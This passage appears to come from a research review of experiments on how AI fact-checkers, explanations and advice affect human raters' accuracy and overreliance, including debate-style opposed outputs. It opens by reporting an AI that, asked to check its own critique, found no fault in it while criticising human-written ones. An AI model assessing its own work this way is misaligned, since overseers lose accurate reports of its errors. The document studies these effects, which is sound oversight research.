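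In a very small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people used the same AI-written critique to rate a paper submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. The average fell only from 5.75 to 5.25, but the range shrank from five points to one. Four ratings can't establish an effect, though the pattern is what one would expect if the critique had anchored everyone to the same view. The agreement would be misleading if the reviewer who gave a 3 had seen a serious flaw that the critique left out. Having the AI check its own critique was no safeguard, because it found nothing wrong there, though it raised several concerns about the critiques that people had written.

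## A fact-checking assistant shown in parts

A critique usually contains a claim that something is wrong and a reason, and sometimes a quotation from a source. If raters do worse with a critique, an experimenter can't tell which part misled them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built an AI fact-checker at Google DeepMind and showed different raters different parts of its output. Raters did best when they saw what the AI had found but not its conclusion, but even this stopped helping once they had more practice.

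### The assistant's output

The raters judged whether single sentences were accurate. Jain and colleagues took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical example is the claim that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilizers for algae. The researchers used the majority label of three people trained in fact-checking as ground truth.

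The fact-checker is a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained on fact-checks that people had written. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, explains whether they support each claim, and gives a verdict. For a sentence that calls strawberries a good source of vitamin C, the output looks roughly like this:

| Part | What the rater sees |
|---|---|
| Search results | The AI's queries, with links and short extracts from web pages |
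| Evidence | Selected quotations: adults need 40 mg a day, and 100 g of strawberries contain 58.8 mg |
| Reasoning | The separate claims, and why the quotations support them |
| Verdict | Accurate |
| Confidence | High (95%) |

A program checks that every quotation appears word for word in the search results, so the AI can't invent quotations, though it can still choose misleading ones.

Jain and colleagues ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs, which left about 33. The AI's verdict was the majority answer among these, and its confidence was the share of them that gave that answer. For example, if the answer is "accurate" in 20 of 33 outputs, the AI's confidence is 61%. Because there are only two possible verdicts, the confidence can't be lower than 50%.

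### Where people beat the AI

Over all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time. Unaided people recruited online were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority verdict on each sentence. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the unaided majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%.

A developer would most want human judgment on these sentences. They are also a hard test for an aid, because the assistant is less accurate than the people it is supposed to help.

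Jain and colleagues then divided their raters into ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked without the AI's help. One saw only the search results, and another also saw the selected quotations. Six saw various combinations of the reasoning, the verdict and the confidence. The last group saw two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. Everyone could also search the web, and the aided groups read several warnings that the AI might be wrong.

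| What raters saw | Accuracy on all 280 sentences | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposed outputs | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

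Evidence without a verdict was the only aid that raised overall accuracy significantly (p = 0.023). The size of the gain depends on which of the paper's figures for unaided raters is correct. The caption of its main chart gives 69.3%, which would make the gain 4.0 points, but the appendix repeatedly gives 67.3%. The accuracy formula, which weights raters' accuracy by how often the aid is right and wrong, can settle this:

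- with evidence: 0.605 × 79.3 + 0.395 × 64.0 = 73.3%
- without an aid: 0.605 × 71.3 + 0.395 × 61.5 = 67.4%

The unaided result matches the appendix to within rounding, so the caption is probably wrong and the gain is 6.0 points. Most of that gain comes from sentences the AI judged correctly.

### What the verdict adds and what it costs

The reasoning and verdicts had much larger effects in both directions. Raters who saw them along with the evidence were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, or 84% if they also saw its confidence. These two aids reduced under-reliance more than any others, but they also did the most damage when the AI was wrong. The 45% in the table is calculated from the formula, using 86% for the other sentences and 69.8% overall.

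Seeing the reasoning and verdicts therefore raised raters' scores by about 15 points when the AI was right and lowered them by about 16 when it was wrong. Such an aid helps overall only if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time. This AI was right 60.5% of the time, just above that threshold, so the overall gain was about two points, too small to distinguish from chance. Raters who saw only the evidence scored higher in both cases, so on these figures evidence alone would help however often the AI was right.

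If the effects stayed the same on easier sentences, the verdict would become the better aid once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. A team that tested both aids on a random sample of sentences could reasonably choose the verdict, then use it on the sentences where the other aid works better. Jain and colleagues therefore recommend testing an aid on the cases people will actually judge.

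The assistant described a confidence of 65% as "low", so the confidence display should have warned raters on all 280 of these sentences. Yet when the verdict was wrong, raters who saw the verdict and its confidence but no reasoning still did significantly worse than unaided raters (p = 0.042).

Raters who saw only the verdict did not do significantly worse when it was wrong, but this is weak evidence that showing a verdict alone is safe. On the log-odds scale of the paper's statistical model, the drop for raters who saw the verdict and confidence was 0.356. One of the groups without a significant drop had nearly the same estimate, 0.343. Either figure corresponds to a fall from 61.5% to about 53%.

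### How firm the result for evidence is

The harm from wrong verdicts with reasoning is well established within this experiment (p < 0.001), but the benefit of evidence is less certain. Jain and colleagues compared nine aids with no aid. If none of the aids had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a 19% chance of at least one result as strong as the one for evidence. Evidence did significantly better than the two opposed outputs and the verdict with confidence, but its 3.5-point lead over evidence with reasoning and verdicts could be due to chance.

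The experiment also doesn't rule out some harm from evidence when the AI is wrong. The 64.0% with evidence is higher than the unaided 61.5%, but the paper's estimates for single aids on these sentences are uncertain by roughly eight or nine points either way, so the true effect could be a loss of several points.

Jain and colleagues repeated three of the conditions with a bonus. People who got at least 80% of their ratings right received twice their usual pay for the hour. Unaided raters improved from about 61% to 67% on the sentences that the AI got wrong. Evidence brought overall accuracy to 72.4%, compared with 68.9% for unaided raters who could earn the same bonus, and this smaller gap was not significant. Wrong verdicts with reasoning still clearly lowered accuracy. The money seems to have made people try harder on difficult sentences without making them more sceptical of the AI. (The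 aided groups did this a week after the unaided one, so the comparison is not exact.)

Every aid made raters slower. Those who saw only search results took longest and gained nothing, so the benefit of the quotations probably didn't come just from spending more time on each sentence. Raters who saw the quotations didn't have to work through a page of search results to find the useful lines, because the AI had already done that for them.

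The order in which people see an answer and its evidence may matter too. Recchia and colleagues found that doing research made people more confident in an AI answer they had already read, even when it was wrong. Raters in DeepMind's evidence group weren't shown an answer they could try to confirm. The two experiments used different tasks and people, so the comparison only suggests that hiding the verdict protected raters.

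### Two opposed explanations

Raters shown only one explanation might follow it because they never see the case against it. Jain and colleagues therefore showed raters the best-scoring output whose verdict was "accurate" alongside the best-scoring one whose verdict was "inaccurate" for the same sentence. Each output also contained search results, evidence and reasoning. This is a one-round version of debate, an AI safety proposal in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.

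Showing raters both outputs removed the over-reliance that showing only one had caused. These raters did about as well as unaided raters when the AI's majority verdict was wrong, but no better when it was right. Their overall accuracy of 64.9% was the lowest of any group, though not significantly below that of unaided raters.

One possible reason is length. The two outputs together were twice as long as the next longest aid, and Jain and colleagues suspect that many raters ignored them. The AI had also not been trained to argue a side. The two arguments came from runs that had reached different verdicts, so one could be weak without being obviously wrong. The experiment is therefore a poor test of what a well-designed debate could do.

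Showing both sides also hides which verdict the AI favours. The rater loses little useful information on these sentences, because the AI is right only 60.5% of the time, but would lose more if the AI were more accurate.

### Sending only the unsure cases to people

Since the AI was better on most sentences and people were better on the 280, Jain and colleagues combined the two. The AI decides every sentence on which its confidence is above 62%, and people decide the rest, which is only about 15% of the sentences.

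The combination was right 89.3% of the time when it used the unaided raters' majority verdicts, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. To test it with raters who had evidence, the researchers ran a further round in which 264 people saw the search results and quotations. Their individual ratings of the 280 sentences were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority verdicts were right 84.5% of the time. Using these majority verdicts raised the combination's accuracy to 91.3%.

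The AI alone gets about 1,682 of the 1,918 sentences right, including 169 of the 280. The aided majority gets 237 of those 280 right, so using its verdicts for them adds 68 correct verdicts, or about 3.5 percentage points overall.

Taking a majority raised accuracy from 75.1% to 84.5%. It would have gained little if the shared aid had made the raters wrong together on most sentences. Five fully independent raters with this accuracy would reach about 90%, so the raters did share some errors. Some shared errors are inevitable when certain sentences are hard for everyone, with or without an aid.

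The 91.3% might be lower elsewhere, for two reasons. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, and they acknowledge that they had no separate set for choosing it. They also opened the evidence round to everyone who had taken part before, while the unaided verdicts behind the 89.3% came from the first round, so some of the two-point difference could be due to practice.

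### Raters with more practice

A later round supports that suspicion. Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters, who by then had done more fact-checking, and ran four conditions averaging 471 people each. Unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%. On the 280 difficult sentences they were right 74.1% of the time, up from 67.3% and only a point below the people who had seen evidence in the previous round.

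Evidence no longer helped significantly. Combining the AI with unaided majorities gave 90.3%, and combining it with evidence-aided majorities gave 90.5%. (Each sentence had fewer ratings than in the round that produced 91.3%, so these figures are comparable with each other but not with that one.)

Showing people the full output, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, now lowered their accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004). When the output left out confidence, the drop was smaller and just short of significant.

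A simple model of deference can explain why better raters lose more. Suppose that people accept the AI's verdict on a random fraction c of the sentences and judge the rest as they would without help. If r is their own accuracy and q is the AI's, then

assisted accuracy = (1 − c)·r + c·q,

so the change is c(q − r). With r at 74.1% and q at 60.5%, a fall of 4.1 points corresponds to accepting the verdict on about 30% of sentences. In the earlier experiment, the same model predicts that less practised raters would also have lost accuracy, because 67.3% is still above 60.5%. They gained a little instead, so they must have learned something from the evidence or reasoning that made up for the deference. Practised raters may have had less to learn.

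This would fit Kong and colleagues' account of overlapping evidence, in which an aid adds nothing when it repeats what a person already knows. Someone who has become good at searching may find the same quotations without the assistant. The improvement may also have come from weaker raters dropping out of the pool, or from some unaided raters learning in sessions where they had the aid, since people could take part in several of the later conditions.

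Whatever the cause, the aid that worked best for new raters no longer helped the same pool a few rounds later. A developer who tests an aid only once, on newcomers, could keep paying for it after it has stopped working, or keep showing verdicts after they have started to do harm. Having raters do a random share of the work without the aid would reveal both problems.

### From sentences to pairs of answers

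No rater in this study compared two outputs. A rough calculation suggests how the results might carry over. Suppose that one answer contains a false sentence and the other a true one in its place, as with the two oven temperatures. A rater checks each sentence separately, picks the answer whose sentence seems accurate, and flips a coin if both sentences get the same verdict. Let a be the rater's accuracy on true sentences and b the accuracy on false ones. The rater gets both right with probability ab, and gets exactly one right with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a), in which case the coin decides. So

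P(correct choice) = ab + ½[a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)] = (a + b)/2.

The chance of choosing correctly is the average of the two accuracies, so an aid that raises both by six points raises that chance by six points. Raters might do better, because seeing 350 °F beside 375 °F shows them what to check. They might do worse, because a real verdict depends on tone and length as well as facts, and a rater who knows which temperature is right can still choose the friendlier answer.

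In the oven example, the evidence would be a quoted conversion table that gives 180 °C as 356 °F. The table applies equally to both answers and includes no judgment about which is better. Evidence about only one answer would be less neutral. If the AI quoted three sources on Answer A's claims and none on Answer B's, raters might take the imbalance as a sign that one answer is better.

The study also leaves open what happens when the evidence itself is misleading. Jain and colleagues count the AI as wrong when its final verdict is wrong, but acknowledge that the quotations behind a wrong verdict can be accurate and useful. In the strawberry example, the AI could quote both vitamin C figures correctly and then misread them. A rater who saw only the quotations could still reach the right answer, while one who saw the reasoning might repeat the mistake. The 64.0% therefore shows that evidence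 did no clear harm when the AI drew the wrong conclusion, but not that misleading evidence does no harm. An experimenter could test this by planting one-sided quotations among the real ones, much as Riley and colleagues planted false error marks in translations.

Evidence of this kind also requires a question that sources can answer, such as how much vitamin C is in a strawberry, which a web search can settle. No quotation can establish whether a greeting is pleasant.

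### Follow-on studies

Rishub Jain, first author on the DeepMind study, also led two later projects that tried other aids on a wider range of tasks. The earlier one, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, for the questions on which the AI was least confident. People were right 28.4% of the time without the aid and 38.3% with it, while the AI alone scored 37.7%.

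The gain was 17.4 points when the AI's preferred answer was right and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. Weighted by the AI's accuracy, the two gains average 9.9 points (0.377 × 17.4 + 0.623 × 5.3), which matches the overall improvement. Xu and colleagues interpret the uneven gains as over-reliance, although people did slightly better on average with a wrong suggestion than with none. The paper also found that people tended to fix on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was right, which is better evidence of undue influence.

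Combining people with the AI helped much less than it had in fact-checking, raising accuracy over the whole test set from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. The DeepMind arrangement depends on the AI being unsure on those questions, but the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which ones they were. On tasks that involved spotting deception, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

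The later project came from Sampura Research, where Jain now works. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items. Three people judged each item under each condition. Some saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, in random order, with reasons but no confidence scores. Others saw the question split into smaller ones, many of which Google's Gemini had already answered.

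| Accuracy of the three-person majority | Unaided | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers, when Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Smaller questions, when Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Candidate answers, all items | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Smaller questions, all items | 62.5% | 64.5% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes. When the AI was right, the candidate answers raised accuracy by 7.3 points and the smaller questions raised it by 11.5. When Sonnet was wrong, the candidate answers lowered accuracy by 16.1 points. The formula again explains the totals. For the candidate answers to break even, Sonnet had to be right about 69% of the time, and it was right 65% of the time. For the smaller questions to break even, Gemini had to be right about 56% of the time, and it was right about 63%.

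These comparisons are weaker than DeepMind's. Shi and colleagues ran each condition as a separate study and have no record of assigning people at random. They also tested each aid with only one model, so they can't separate the effect of the aid from that of the model. Both aids worked without web search, which may help explain why the candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26 points on one set of factual questions.

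Their data do include comparison queries, 800 pairs of chatbot replies for which the correct answer is whichever reply the original user preferred. On the pairs held out for testing, unaided majorities matched the user 46% of the time and majorities shown Sonnet's candidates 50%, so neither was clearly better than chance. But the candidates strongly influenced raters. When Sonnet ranked the wrong reply first but also listed the correct one, raters picked the correct one only 16% of the time, even though they couldn't see the ranking. Unaided majorities chose correctly on roughly 36% of the pairs that Sonnet got wrong.

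In one pair, a user had asked whether music can have bad effects. Both replies made the same four points, but Reply A ended with a question about whether these resembled what the user had seen in a movie, while Reply B had a generic introduction and conclusion. The user and all three unaided raters preferred A. Sonnet's explanation described B as more complete and A's movie question as unprompted, and all three raters who saw this explanation chose B.

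The objection was reasonable given what was on the screen, but the researchers had left out the earlier conversation, where the user had presumably mentioned the movie. Shi and colleagues therefore don't count the raters' choice as a reasoning error. They suggest that researchers test aids that supply evidence instead of answers. For this pair, the relevant evidence would have been the missing conversation.

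## Explanations and overreliance in decision-support experiments

Sonnet's candidate answers always came with reasons, so we can't tell from Shi and colleagues' data how much of the harm came from the reasons rather than the answers. Decision-support experiments can separate the two. In many of them, some people see an AI's answer alone and others see the same answer with an explanation. The tasks involve reviews, mazes and puzzles instead of pairs of AI outputs, but nearly all have right answers.

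### Explanations from an AI no better than its users

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, observed that earlier studies had found explanations helpful in settings where the AI was much more accurate than the people it advised. In one, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that made people accept the AI's answer more often would have raised their scores, whether or not they understood its reasons.

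Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted either the words that had most influenced the AI or a phrase that a researcher had picked. For the LSAT, it was an argument of at most two sentences that a researcher had written or condensed from a preparation book.

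On beer reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time and unaided people 82%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%. With an explanation of the answer as well, they reached 88%, and no kind of explanation significantly changed overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. But on beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer tended to raise accuracy when the answer was right and lower it when the answer was wrong.

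The comparison was demanding because the confidence figure was already a good guide to whether the AI was right. The AI was right on 24 of the 25 beer reviews where it was most confident, and on 18 of the other 25. Explanations might add more where confidence is a weaker guide.

Book reviews were an exception, as explanations there raised accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could recognize these mistakes without help, and may have learned from them to trust the AI less. The researchers also tried explaining both possible answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on those questions, as intended, but didn't become significantly more accurate overall.

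The wider literature also shows that helping people does not guarantee the best available result. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations improved on that baseline where people were better than the AI and fell short of it where the AI was better.

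Their update, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers on generative AI, which AI agents found and read. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation. This doesn't contradict Bansal and colleagues, who had criticized the comparison with people alone because, if the AI is better than the people, they gain even by accepting its answers blindly. Studies with explanations may also differ from the rest in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

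### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people choose whether to over-rely on AI based on the effort involved, and that explanations can reduce over-reliance. People can engage with the task by solving it or checking the AI's answer, or they can accept the answer without effort. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task, so the explanation gave people no new reason to engage.

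A simple formula captures the main idea. Suppose that a right answer is worth B to the person, that the AI is right with probability q, and that checking costs c and always corrects a mistake. Accepting the answer is worth qB on average, and checking is worth B − c. Checking therefore pays when

c < (1 − q)B.

An explanation can reduce the effort of checking an AI's answer, and a bonus can increase the reward for a correct decision. When the AI is more accurate, checking has a smaller expected benefit, so people have less reason to do it.

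Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw a highlighted path to that exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In the first of five studies, with 340 people, the highlighted path made no clear difference on 10-by-10 or 25-by-25 mazes. On 50-by-50 mazes, which are slow to solve by eye, it reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy. The researchers had also expected less over-reliance on the 25-by-25 mazes, so we can't use their account to predict precisely how hard a task must be for highlighting to help.

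The form of the explanation also mattered. Written directions ("left, up, right") are tedious to trace through a maze, and people who got them accepted wrong exits about as often as people who saw only the suggestion. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the participants accepted a wrong exit, but there were only 15 of them. In another study, 114 people solved mazes for a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents per correct answer, and they over-relied less when the bonus was larger. By the formula, with q at 80%, checking is worth up to 0.2 cents of effort for the 1-cent bonus and up to 10 cents for the 50-cent bonus.

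These mazes are close to a best case for explanations. A path that reaches the exit proves that the suggestion is right, so it is more like evidence than a written reason, and the researchers deliberately gave every wrong path a visible fault. A language model can produce an argument for a wrong answer with no fault that a reader would notice. This probably explains why the two sets of results differ, and it gives a practical test for explanations in comparison queries, which is whether the rater can check them. In the oven example, the rater can check the sum 180 × 9/5 + 32 = 356, much like the highlighted path, but "B is more thorough" offers nothing to check. Raters who earn the same whether they are right or wrong have little reason to do even a short check.

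### Passages, explanations and arguments for both sides

Text offers a harder test than mazes. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 80 people in five groups each judged 20 claims that other people had written to fool fact-checkers. Some saw ten Wikipedia passages, some saw an explanation by ChatGPT that included its verdict, and some saw ChatGPT argue both that the claim was true and that it was false. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, was right on about 78% of the claims.

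| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, people were right 73% of the time with passages and 74% with an explanation, compared with 59% when they saw only the claim. Relative to passages, explanations raised accuracy by 8 points when ChatGPT was right and lowered it by 19 when it was wrong, so the two aids would give equal accuracy if ChatGPT were right about 70% of the time. An experiment that reported only the overall totals would have missed this difference.

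Checking a claim took about 1 minute with an explanation, compared with 2.5 minutes with passages. A developer could use the saved time to add raters, but this wouldn't correct the errors that the explanation causes. If each rater is right 35% of the time when the explanation is wrong, a majority of three is right only about 28% of the time, even if they otherwise err independently.

In about 41% of the cases where people resisted a wrong explanation, they had noticed that it contradicted itself. One true claim was that the judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT labeled it false, but its explanation named a Massachusetts town and a New York cemetery. Wrong explanations didn't always contradict themselves, though, and many people said that they found the explanations convincing or knew too little about the subject to disagree.

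Showing people both sides removed the over-reliance but lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points when ChatGPT's single explanation would have been right. People mostly chose whichever argument seemed stronger, and ChatGPT could argue well for a false claim. It also sometimes failed to argue its assigned side, which revealed the answer. People who saw two arguments did no better than those who saw only the passages, and adding an explanation to the passages did not significantly improve accuracy either. With 16 people per group, Si and colleagues could have missed moderate differences, but Jain and colleagues later found that new raters did best with evidence and no verdict, which is consistent with these results.

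### Puzzles, logic questions and a result that weakened

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave students visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern was missing, along with an AI's answer. When the AI was wrong, students who also read a fluent explanation found the right answer 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for students who instead saw the probability the AI gave to each option.

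The evidence for that contrast is thin. Each group had 20 students, and each student saw four wrong answers, so the figures correspond to about 13 and 30 successes out of 80. A test across all four groups with AI help gave p = .055, which misses the usual threshold for significance. The revised version of the paper reports this result and no longer makes a general claim that probabilities beat explanations.

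This result calls for caution for two further reasons. The explanations came with answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the probabilities came from DCNet, a network built for such puzzles, so the two groups saw different mistakes, and one model's mistakes may have been easier to reject. The measure also counts a success only if the student finds the right answer. Unaided students solved 24.6% of the puzzles, so many who distrusted the AI would still have failed, and a low score partly reflects the difficulty of the puzzles as well as over-reliance.

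In a separate study, 80 students answered LSAT questions, and explanations did best on every measure. The table puts the two studies together. In both, the AI was right on six of the ten questions.

| Task and aid | Accepted the AI's right answers | Corrected its wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, AI-written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
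| LSAT, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT, expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

In the LSAT experiment, only the students given AI-written explanations beat the AI's own 60%, and they were significantly more accurate than every other group. Their lead in correcting wrong answers is less certain, because the paper gives identical test statistics for accuracy and for corrections, which suggests that one of them is a copying error. The study also had no unaided group, so it can't show whether students did worse on the AI's wrong answers than they would have alone.

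The expert-written explanations came from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, where they added nothing beyond what a display of confidence provided. ChatGPT-5's explanations were better, perhaps because they gave students more steps to check. Written explanations may also suit logic questions better than puzzles, because readers can compare text with text instead of translating it back into shapes. Probabilities may have done poorly on the LSAT because ChatGPT-5 often assigned very high ones to wrong answers. Cohen and colleagues changed the task, the model and the style of explanation together, so they can't tell which of these mattered.

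### The formats people prefer

If an explanation helps only when people can check it, its layout should matter. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 solve problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge and present its reasoning in six formats. They then inserted one error into some of the solutions, asked 50 people to find any errors, and later asked them which format they preferred.

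| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms on correct solutions | Located the inserted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Most common result of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then its use | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

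The most popular format, a plan followed by its execution, produced more than twice as many false alarms as plain steps. The series of smaller problems, which people chose most often as the best format for critical evaluation, produced the most false alarms.

The differences in false alarms may not be real. Each person looked for errors in only one problem, shown in all six formats, so each format's rates come from at most 50 judgments, split between correct and flawed solutions. The percentages fit 2 false alarms out of 26 for plain steps and 5 out of 26 for the plan, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap in locating errors is much larger, but the formats also differed in length and wording, and the researchers inserted errors about general knowledge into only two of them. The study does make clear that a developer shouldn't choose an aid by asking raters which one they like.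 The plan won by 13 votes to 11, and the people who voted for it couldn't know how many errors they had missed.

### Advice and the loss of "I don't know"

In the experiments with reviews, mazes, claims and puzzles, people had to choose an answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, let people decline to answer. In five experiments with 3,132 people in total, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They picked questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

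In the first four experiments, people could ask the AI for advice. "Don't know" answers fell sharply in all four, for example from 36% to 6% in the first. The fifth experiment resembles a comparison query with an aid, because the advice appeared on the screen without their asking. Half of its 853 participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

| Share of answers | No advice | Advice displayed | No advice, money at stake | Advice displayed, money at stake |
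|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't know | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |
| Right | 27% | 7% | 27% | 14% |
| Wrong (the remainder) | 38% | 92% | 34% | 79% |

The share of right answers fell by 20 points, so the advice replaced some right answers as well as filling gaps in people's knowledge. In the experiment that measured confidence, people without a bonus rated theirs at 30 out of 100 when they had no access to the AI and 76 when they did. A bonus made people somewhat more willing to decline or to overrule the AI, but most of the effect remained.

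The change may have been sensible delegation. Marcoccia and colleagues rule this out because the AI was usually wrong, but people had no obvious way to know that it was so bad at these questions, and someone who expects advice to be right more often than not should answer even with 10 cents at stake. The experiments show how people respond to a fluent answer that they can't check, which is a common position for a rater, but not what happens when the advice is usually right. In that case, fewer "don't know" answers might be an improvement.

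The result matters for tie options. A rater may call a tie because they judge the two outputs equally good or because they can't tell which is better. Displayed advice could eliminate ties of the second kind. Suppose that 36 of 100 raters can't tell which output is better and the rest split 32 to 32. If 34 of the undecided raters follow an aid that recommends A, the split becomes 66 to 32. If the developer drops the remaining ties, the Bradley–Terry formula gives A a lead of about 0.7 points, even though the raters who had an opinion were evenly divided.

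Offering "equally good" and "can't tell" as separate answers would at least make such a shift visible. Nobody in these experiments compared two outputs, and an aid that marks differences without recommending either output may have a weaker effect. Raters could still use a marked difference to break a tie.

### Who leaves the AI's errors in place

People differ in how readily they accept what an AI suggests, so the choice of raters affects the result too. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, including the errors, and experts had established the correct values. Each person checked ten tables. Only the last seven counted, and four of those had wrong suggestions.

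A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants filled in a survey about AI and automation. Those with more favourable attitudes left more of the wrong suggestions uncorrected and were less accurate overall. Attitudes predicted this better than age, sex or ethnicity did. The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so some related trait may be responsible.

Sceptics also changed more of the suggestions that were right, so their better overall score depends on how often the AI was wrong. Suppose a sceptic is 10 percentage points more likely than an enthusiast to reject any suggestion, right or wrong. The sceptic then scores 1.4 points higher than the enthusiast if four in seven suggestions are wrong, but 7.1 points lower if only one in seven is wrong. A developer who hired only sceptics to check a good AI could easily end up with worse labels.

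Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to disagree. Half of the participants only had to mark a suggestion as wrong, while the others also had to enter the correct value. The extra step led to fewer corrections, as expected if people rely on suggestions more when checking them takes more effort. It prevented some mistaken corrections as well as some good ones, and it didn't clearly change accuracy. Disagreeing also takes more work than agreeing in many rating tasks. The people who saw Yan and colleagues' tables, for instance, had to give reasons only if they changed their verdict. Asking for a reason either way would remove this incentive to keep the first verdict.

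A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of participants made no difference, unlike the 50 cents per maze in Vasconcelos and colleagues' study. A prize that most people won't win gives them less reason to check each answer. Effort alone also couldn't fix some errors. People caught 82% of the suggestions with a wrong digit but only 31% of those that broke a rule about which emissions to count. Everyone saw suggestions, so the study can't show how many of these errors people would have made without them.

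### Deciding before seeing the advice

One remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people who looked at photographs of meals and chose a substitute for the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested substitutes and gave an explanation. Some people saw its suggestions at once. Others had to decide first and could then revise, had to click a button to see the suggestions, or had to wait 30 seconds for them.

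The three designs that interrupted people reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestions immediately, but people still accepted some wrong suggestions on meals they would have judged better alone. The main comparison groups the three designs together, so it is weaker evidence that deciding first in particular helps. However, Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people made better decisions when they saw an AI's recommendation only after deciding for themselves.

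People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, finding them harder and trusting them less. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, so a developer might see little improvement from raters who don't. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the interruptions also made people less likely to accept correct suggestions.

People who decide first have an answer of their own to defend. In another of Cohen and colleagues' studies, 27 students solved puzzles alone, then saw an AI's answer, and finally an explanation of it. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer about 82% of the time if they had been least confident in their own, but 36% of the time if they had been most confident. Relying on confidence this way would be a good habit if confident students were usually right, but the study doesn't establish that they were.

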